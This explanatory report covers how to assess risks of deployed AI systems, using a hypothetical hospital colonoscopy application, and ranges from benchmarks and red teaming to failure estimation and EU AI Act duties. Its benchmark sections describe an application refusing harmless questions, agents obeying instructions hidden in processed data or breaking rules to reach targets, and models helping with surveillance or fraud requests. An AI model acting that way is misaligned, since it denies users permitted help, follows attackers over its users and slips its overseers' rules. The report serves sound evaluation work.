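| Annotators' scores on the five shared questions | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
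|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Red teaming now gives a higher score than field testing for all three applications, as one would expect if attackers cause more failures than ordinary users. Model testing gives the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third. With so few prompts, this is weak evidence about model testing in general, but it is a good reason not to substitute one kind of test for another.

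The separate answers are more informative than the totals. Field testers of TV Spoilers typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers, but they rated its helpfulness and completeness only at the midpoint of the scale. Annotators still recorded guardrail violations. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so the application may have avoided spoilers partly by refusing harmless questions. A test that only searched the answers for spoilers would miss such refusals.

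### When graders know the user's circumstances

ARIA changed the prompts, the people and some of the questions between its tests, so it can't show which change caused a difference. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and changed only what the grader knew about the user. They collected advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions inspired by Reddit posts. People with professional experience in these fields invented user profiles with low, medium and high vulnerability. The high-vulnerability profiles combined several problems, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

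A model judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose slightly. A single score for a generic user can therefore hide a serious risk to one group and overstate the risk to another.

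People may mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so the researchers also added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. This raised the average score for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would mention. The two lists largely overlapped.

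The study gives better evidence that the information given to the judge affects its scores than that the lower scores are correct. Nobody checked the judge's scores against experts' scores, and the judge may mark an answer down simply because the profile describes someone in trouble. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale. The pattern appeared for all three models in both fields, but the same judge graded everything, so any bias in its grading would also have appeared throughout.

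The colonoscopy application could have the same problem. Suppose it recommends a return in ten years, and a grader who sees only the two reports marks this as correct. A grader who also knew that the patient's father and sister had had bowel cancer would object. The recommendation was correct given the two reports, so a better model would not help. The hospital would have to add the family history to the input or exclude such patients from the application.

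### Do tests rank models in the same order?

A deployer choosing a model mainly needs to know which candidate is best. If a general benchmark and a context-based test rank the candidates in the same order, the deployer can use the benchmark for that decision instead of the more expensive test.

Li and colleagues compared the rankings of twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it processes, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

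The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. For each model, they add up its ranks on the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, while unrelated rankings give more similar totals. With *m* rankings of *n* models and no ties,

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. Identical rankings give 1. Four random rankings give 0.25 on average, and Li and colleagues got 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. The four benchmarks therefore showed no sign of agreeing on which models are safer.

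Two details weaken this result. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models scored 0.00 and the other 0.02, so that benchmark barely ranked them. The AgentDojo scores are also surprising, because attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted every attack on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think these models really are vulnerable because they follow instructions so well. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus a security score, so it is worth checking that they read that score the right way round. If they didn't, the strongest correlation they found, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

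Rankings were much more stable within a single benchmark. AgentDojo places the same kind of attack in different work settings, including banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Between four of the five settings, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. This suggests that a ranking may hold in a new setting if the risk stays the same, even when it doesn't hold for a different risk.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) found a similar pattern. It asked five open models to help with harm in seven areas, including human trafficking, election manipulation, scientific fraud and surveillance. Gemma 3 gave substantial help with 44% of the requests on average, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. Within labour abuse, the five models together never helped to exploit migrants but helped with 84% of the requests to monitor workers, so a company that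 sells workplace software would learn little from the average.

The area of harm explained 36% of the variation in Bugaud's results, while the choice of model explained 15%. Yet the models ranked in roughly the same order from one area to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. With only five models, none of the 21 correlations was statistically significant on its own, but all were positive. As in the earlier studies of retrieval, a general test seems more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how often it will fail.

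There are two reasons for some caution about the percentages. Bugaud chose the areas partly because the law treats them so differently, which probably widened the range. His main judge, Gemma 3, also graded its own answers, though a second judge, Llama 3.3, agreed closely with it on a sample of 140 answers, none of them Llama's own. In a repeat with five closed models in a coding product, average compliance was much lower, between 0.2% and 12.6%. These averages could still be misleading, since GPT-4.1 averaged 12.6% but helped with 35% of the requests in each of two areas, scientific fraud and surveillance.

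### When general models do better

A product made for a specific field is not necessarily safer than a general one, though a context-based approach can tempt deployers to assume it is. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 benchmark items, and the general models did better. In a later version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, general models did better on two benchmarks and on real queries from clinicians.

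The results on real queries matter most here, because higher benchmark scores alone might only have meant that the general models were better at exam-like questions. The general models also did better on the real queries, so the study offers some evidence that medical benchmark scores can predict which kind of system gives better answers to working clinicians. It does not show that the scores predict how often doctors will make mistakes when using those answers.

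The study caused a dispute. A reviewer of the first version thought the finding that general models score highly on benchmarks might be broadly right, but wrote that the design had "fundamental flaws" that undermined the study's conclusions. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that there is still a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

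Other medical tests give mixed results on whether medical training helps. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, although one medical model, MedGemma-27B, frequently came second. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove medical training useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to a range of systems and found that medical training did not reliably make answers safer and could make harmful answers easier to act on.

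*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that the clinical tools did better than the general models, the opposite of what Vishwanath and colleagues found. Its benchmark has 1,100 tasks based on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist, and experts judged how much harm each of 4,249 possible medical decisions could do. Both studies may be right, because a system can give fuller and better-written answers overall but also recommend dangerous steps more often. The studies may also have tested different versions of the products.

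A hospital should test the general model and the specialised tool on the same cases. If its main concern is harmful recommendations, a harm benchmark is probably a better guide than a medical knowledge benchmark. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) notes that *First, do NOHARM* found a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, even though such systems do very well on knowledge tests. Neither benchmark includes the hospital's own abbreviations, so the hospital would still need to run a small test on its own reports.

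### Predicting later failures

The best comparison would be with failures that occur after launch, but there is very little evidence about these. Li and colleagues report that nobody has checked agent benchmark results against real incident data. The closest evidence is discouraging. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well members of the public did with medical chatbots, and Epic's sepsis model did much worse on one hospital system's records than the company had reported.

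Context-based methods have not been shown to identify failures reliably either. The two English hospital teams that analysed antibiotic treatment missed nine of the 22 relevant failures in their hospitals' incident reports. A hospital that wants to know which of its tests gave useful warning has to record the results and later check them against the failures that occurred.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers find ten different failure modes in the colonoscopy application's first year of logs. The hospital's own tests had flagged six of them in advance (60%), and a general benchmark had flagged one (10%). The hospital should also count the flagged failures that did not appear in the logs, because a team could predict every failure by listing everything it can imagine.

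This calculation can underrate good tests. If the hospital's tests had found 15 other failures and the developers had fixed them all before launch, those failures would never appear in the logs, so the calculation would not count them. To avoid this, the hospital could run the unfixed version in a silent trial. The people who review the results should not know which failures the tests predicted, because they may look harder for those.

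### Why context-based results are hard to compare or repeat

A general benchmark can give every model the same questions, but a context-based assessment gets much of its value from details specific to one setting. According to Schwartz and colleagues, evaluators who automate the work lose some of those details and may not notice what they have lost, while work left to people stays slow and small in scale. Two teams may also reach quite different conclusions about which risks matter in the same system.

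ARIA's results depend heavily on human judgment. In the uncalibrated annotations, annotators judged 741 times whether an application had broken a guardrail, and in 111 of those cases (15%) they couldn't tell. Four of the five groups of questions had only two annotators, so replacing one annotator could noticeably change the scores. The planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations that NIST published in September 2026 should help others follow the same steps, but they could still get different results.

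Using model judges does not solve this problem. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which agreement between different model judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge was quite consistent with itself, however. A hospital can therefore use one judge to compare two versions of its application, but it shouldn't compare its score with one that another hospital got from a different judge.

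Two hospitals could make part of their results comparable by sharing some of their tests. For example, both could test the same ten failure modes on the same 200 anonymised reports, with the same grading rules, and then add cases from their own laboratories. They would report the two parts separately, because different results on the local reports might only mean that one laboratory writes more clearly, whereas the shared reports would give evidence of how the applications differ.

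### How BenchRisk assesses benchmarks

General benchmarks can also mislead the people who rely on them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, applied risk assessment to the benchmarks themselves. They studied 26 of them and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could give its users faulty information, along with 196 ways to reduce those risks. Their method, BenchRisk, scores each benchmark on five qualities:

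- comprehensiveness, or how well it covers what it claims to measure;
- intelligibility, or whether users can understand the results;
- consistency, or whether the results are stable;
- correctness, or whether they are free of bias and error;
- longevity, or whether the benchmark stays reliable over time.

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1. Benchmarks earn points for reducing either. One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8, so its initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, and the researchers estimate that this reduces the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure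 mode. The researchers add up the points for each quality and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

AILuminate had the highest average, 74, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. BBQ, the bias benchmark that influenced Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, averaged 49 and got 0 for longevity. Most of the benchmarks did badly on longevity because their creators had published the questions. Publishing them lets other researchers repeat the work, but it also lets developers train on the answers, intentionally or not. Comprehensiveness was another common weakness, and 16 of the 26 had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly to cover it properly.

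BenchRisk depends heavily on judgement, since experts estimated the severities and the effect of each remedy. When five of the researchers scored BBQ separately, their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.53). At least one of them had helped to create AILuminate, the top scorer, and at least one had helped to create BBQ. A high score only means that users are less likely to draw a wrong conclusion from a benchmark, so AILuminate's score of 74 gives a hospital no assurance about how an AI system handles polyp sizes.

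The same questions are useful for a hospital's own tests, because a context-based test can have a very suitable subject and still be a bad test. If the developers have rewritten the instructions many times to fit the same 100 reports, the test has a longevity problem. If the results don't state how many reports contained abbreviations, managers may not understand what a good score covers.

### Which decisions each kind of evidence supports

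The table matches some of the hospital's decisions with the evidence that suits them.

| Decision | Most useful evidence | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose three models to try out of twenty | General benchmarks for the relevant risks | A ranking for one risk may not hold for another |
| Choose between the last three | A test on the hospital's own reports, with each model inside the full application | Small differences may be due to chance |
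| Check for dangerous content unrelated to medicine | General safety tests | The application's instructions and filters can change the result |
| Decide whether clinicians can stop checking summaries | Tests on local reports, followed by a trial with clinicians | Results from another hospital may not apply |
| Protect patients with unusual circumstances | Grading by people who know those circumstances | The application may lack the information it needs |
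| Compare the application with one at another hospital | A shared set of reports, rules and graders | Each hospital's local results may still differ |

When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the size of the local test matters. Suppose one model scores higher than another on a general medical benchmark, but on 300 of the hospital's reports it makes 9 serious errors and the other model makes 6. That difference could easily be chance, so the hospital could reasonably choose the model with the higher benchmark score, or the cheaper one. If the first model made 30 serious errors and the other made 6, the hospital should choose the other model and find out which reports caused the difference.

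## Judging whether enough was found and when to look again

An assessment can find failures but can't show that it has found them all, because a team's list of things to test contains only what somebody thought of, remembered or came across. The Council of Europe calls its own lists of risk factors non-exhaustive, and Khlaaf warns against using hazard analysis as the only way to explore risks. A team can still estimate roughly how much it has missed and judge whether that is acceptable for the decision at hand.

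### Comparing two teams' lists

Assessors can use a method from ecology to estimate how many failures there are to find. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch and mark some, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Similarly, two teams can list failures separately, and assessors can see how many appear on both lists.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that one team finds 24 possible failures in the colonoscopy application, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it finds about half of all failures, its own 20 are half of the total:

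total ≈ 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together, the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different failures, so about 8 remain unfound. The estimate is rough even if all its assumptions hold, because chance affects how many failures the lists share. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be anything from 32 to almost 50.

Someone also has to decide which entries match. "The summary omits a polyp" and "the model counts two polyps out of three" could count as one failure or two. The next table shows how much this decision matters.

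| Failures on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 12 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 16 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

A more serious problem is that teams tend to miss the same failures. The method assumes that each team is as likely to find a failure the other missed as one the other found. In practice, both find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate is usually too low. Suppose there are ten more failures involving other laboratories' reports, which nobody on either team has read. The two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 40, but 50 failures exist and 18 remain unfound.

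The two English hospital teams that analysed antibiotic treatment both left out doses that patients never received, so comparing their lists could not have revealed the gap. A consultant who read the finished analysis named other omitted steps, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Such readers can be hard to find. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 staff to take part, and 14 did. When they asked the other 56 to comment on the results, three replied.

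The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies the model and the other studies the clinic, their lists will have little in common, even if each is nearly complete for its own part. It is better to give both teams the whole system and choose members with different backgrounds.

A hospital can also check its list against past incidents, as Shebl and colleagues did. It could show its team most of the incidents, hold back a random 20, and later count how many of the 20 the list covers. This can reveal failures that both teams missed, as long as somebody reported them.

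### How many testers find how much

Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use a product, have a related formula. If each tester has a probability *p* of finding a given problem, *n* testers who work separately should find this share of all problems:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

It is the same calculation as the one for finding a single failure in a test, with testers in place of test cases.

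| Testers | Share found if *p* = 0.31 | Share found if *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | 98% | 65% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 88% |

The popular advice that five testers are enough is based on the 84% figure. Five may be enough for problems like a confusing button on a website, but a misread laboratory abbreviation is probably much harder to notice. If each tester has a 10% chance of noticing a given problem (*p* = 0.10), it takes 18 testers to find 84% of the problems.

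An average value of *p* can also mislead. Suppose half of the failures are easy to find (*p* = 0.60) and half are hard (*p* = 0.02). The average is still 0.31, but five testers would find 99% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or about 54% overall.

A team also can't reliably measure *p* from its own list. The usability researcher Jeff Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that the true number of problems is never known, so researchers often divide by the number found so far. By that measure, a tester who works alone always finds 100%. The first hospital team in the example found 75% of the 32 known failures but only 60% of the estimated 40.

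### How much assessors differ

Sauro collected 33 results on how much evaluators of the same product agree. Agreement is the number of problems that two evaluators both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. For the invented hospital teams, it is 12/32, or 37.5%. The 33 results ranged from 4% to 75%, with a median of 27%. In the study with the lowest figure, four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, and only one was on all four lists.

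Some of this variation arises because evaluators choose different tasks and watch different users. When evaluators watched the same users, the median rose to 59%. But even when four evaluators analysed the same four recorded sessions in Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, only 20% of the 93 problems were noticed by all four, and 46% by just one. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found such differences among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that any competent assessor would find the dangerous failures.

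The two-team method implies that if two evaluators find equally many problems, and 27% of their combined list was found by both, they have together found about two-thirds of the total. If the overlap is 59%, the estimate rises to about 93%. But the 59% figure comes from people who watched the same sessions, so the estimate doesn't cover problems that did not occur in those sessions.

Low agreement doesn't always mean that evaluators missed something, since some of the listed "problems" may be harmless. Only one of the studies reports the method used to decide whether two descriptions matched. Most of the studies are also more than 15 years old and concern ordinary software.

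Research on AI risk assessments deals mostly with how people score risks or safeguards that are already on a list. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. They differed mainly where a document described a control but they had no evidence to inspect that it was in place. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) found that a language model mostly agreed with people on the risk class of mobile and wearable uses of AI. It agreed less on questions that needed broader judgement, and people's judgements could be inconsistent.

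*LITMUS* (2026) notes that other researchers have found low agreement among people trying to anticipate harms, partly because people's backgrounds affect what they see. But there seems to be no published study comparing independent teams' lists of failure modes for the same AI system. The closest evidence is the usability results, which suggest that a second team will usually find much that the first missed.

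### Deciding to stop

An estimate that eight failures remain unfound doesn't show how serious they are. The 20 failures that only one team found are a better clue. If those all concern layout and wording, another search is probably not worthwhile. But if one of them could mix up two patients' reports, the hospital should keep looking, because other severe failures may be just as hard to find.

The decision also depends on what would happen if an unlisted failure occurred. Clinicians who compare every summary with the original reports may catch a failure that nobody predicted, but once they stop comparing, it reaches the patient unchecked. The same list could therefore be complete enough for a supervised trial but not for unsupervised use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that evaluation results alone are not a measure of risk.

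### Signs of a poor assessment

A manager who receives a finished assessment usually can't repeat it, but can look for signs of careless work. The examples are illustrative.

| Sign | At the hospital | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The failures come from a generic list | The list covers hate speech and weapons but not polyp sizes | The failures that would make no sense in another organisation |
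| No failure has a named source | The document mentions "expert input" without saying whose | The interview, incident, log or step of the analysis behind each failure |
| Scores have no reasons | A wrong interval gets 3 out of 5 for severity, with no explanation | The reason for each score, and any disagreement |
| The tests cannot fail | A test checks only that every summary contains an interval | The results for a deliberately broken version |
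| The deployer alone chose the risks | The department that wants to launch has removed "clinicians stop checking" | A list of the risks it removed, with the reason for each |

The hospital can check the test with little effort by running it on a deliberately broken program, such as one that recommends a return in five years for every patient, whatever the reports contain. If this program passes, the test can't detect a wrong interval.

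Good records make the other signs easier to check. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a report card that lists the date, the team, the system's version, and the assessors' level of access and assumptions. A separate log contains the reasons for each risk estimate. If assessors still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate. This stops a majority from outweighing a well-founded warning, but one very cautious assessor could make every risk look severe.

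### Who should do the assessing

A deployer often has reasons to find few risks. It may have spent the budget, announced a launch date or promised savings. These pressures make the last sign in the table important, because a risk missing from the list never produces a bad test result.

Hiring outsiders helps, but they can have conflicts of interest too. A testing firm that regularly blocks launches may lose clients, and one that also sells safety tools profits from alarming results. Outsiders may also have little say in what they test. In the Singapore pilot, for example, the deployers named the main risks.

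Outsiders may lack access and knowledge, which is the usual objection to relying on them. An outsider might not know what "TVA" means, or that a secretary phones the laboratory whenever a size is missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI, concludes that rigorous risk assessment needs several methods, significant resources and better access. A deployer can provide much of that access itself by letting the assessors read its logs and instructions and talk to its staff.

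The two groups can also share the work. At the hospital, clinicians and developers could describe how the system will be used and propose possible failures. Someone with no stake in the launch would then add to the list of failures, approve it, choose the test reports and see the raw results. That person's fee should not depend on the outcome, and the findings should go to the hospital's patient safety committee as well as the project's manager. If the hospital can't afford a testing firm, it could exchange assessors with another hospital.

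The case for independence rests mainly on incentives. The usability studies show that evaluators differ, but not that outsiders find more than insiders. A mixed group seems safest, since it brings in different knowledge as well as different interests.

### When to assess again

An assessment describes one version of a system in one setting. The Council of Europe recommends a plan for reviewing the assessment until the system goes out of use. The reasons it gives for a review include security weaknesses, harmful events, and changes in the data, the design, the law and people's behaviour. The next table applies this to the hospital, with illustrative entries.

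| Change | Example | Do again | Usually reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | The hospital moves to a new version of Claude | All tests of the whole application, and a short observation if the summaries read differently | The description of the use, the test reports and the experts' answers |
| New tool | The application can now book appointments | The hazard analysis for bookings, and tests of what the application actually books | The existing test cases, to check that nothing else has changed |
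| New user group | Patients start to read the summaries | The description, the consultation and the tests with real users | Test results for the facts and intervals, if the software is the same |
| Changed rule | The task force revises its guidelines | The experts' answers for the intervals that change, and the tests that use them | The reports and the experts' answers about the facts |
| Incident | A patient's return date was years too late | The search for causes, a check of the logs for similar cases, and new test cases | Whatever the cause does not affect |

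A test score applies only to the model version that produced it, so 98% for the old model is no evidence about the new one. The test reports and the experts' answers remain useful for testing new versions until the rules or the laboratory's way of writing reports changes. If a revised guideline affected 40 of 300 labelled reports, checking those 40 would take 12 hours of staff time at Changi's rate of about 30 hours per 100 reports, compared with 90 hours for all 300.

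Reused tests also become less useful as developers adjust the instructions to fit them, so the hospital should add some new reports to every round and not show them to the people who write the instructions.

Some changes have no obvious starting point. Doctors may gradually stop reading the original reports, and a supplier may alter a model without telling anyone. The hospital therefore needs scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months, as well as a list of events that trigger a review. Its contract can require the supplier to report model changes. The hospital can also run the same 50 reports through the model every week and investigate if the answers suddenly change.

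### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory. Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both duties but left the wording of Article 9 unchanged.

| | Article 9 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
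| Who must act | Providers, meaning those who develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it or put it into service under their own name | Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Which systems | All high-risk systems | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, but not critical infrastructure |
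| When to assess | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when something changes |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 December 2027 |

Under Article 9, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must consider the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and data collected after launch. Before launch, they must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable.

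Article 9 does not require a complete list of failures, a particular method such as FMEA, or consultation with affected people. It sets no error rate and does not require an outside assessor, although other rules require one for some products. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It might therefore not fully cover a clinic's decision to shorten the time for checking summaries.

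The assessment under Article 27 describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text. Deployers can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which they must abandon the plan. It also does not require them to test the system, consult affected people or publish the assessment, so a deployer could comply without watching anyone use the system.

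The official form is still a draft, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late, which was one reason for the postponement. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how those standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

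Suppose a public hospital in the EU built the colonoscopy application. If the software counted as high-risk, it would probably be as a medical device under Annex I. Article 9 would then apply to the hospital as provider from August 2028, but Article 27 would not apply, even though a public body would use the software on thousands of patients. Under the EUR-Lex text, the Commission can also limit Article 9 where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

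The Act gives such a hospital some help with access. The supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

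The rules generally apply to systems in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, so the hospital would need to check its legal duties as well as repeat its tests.
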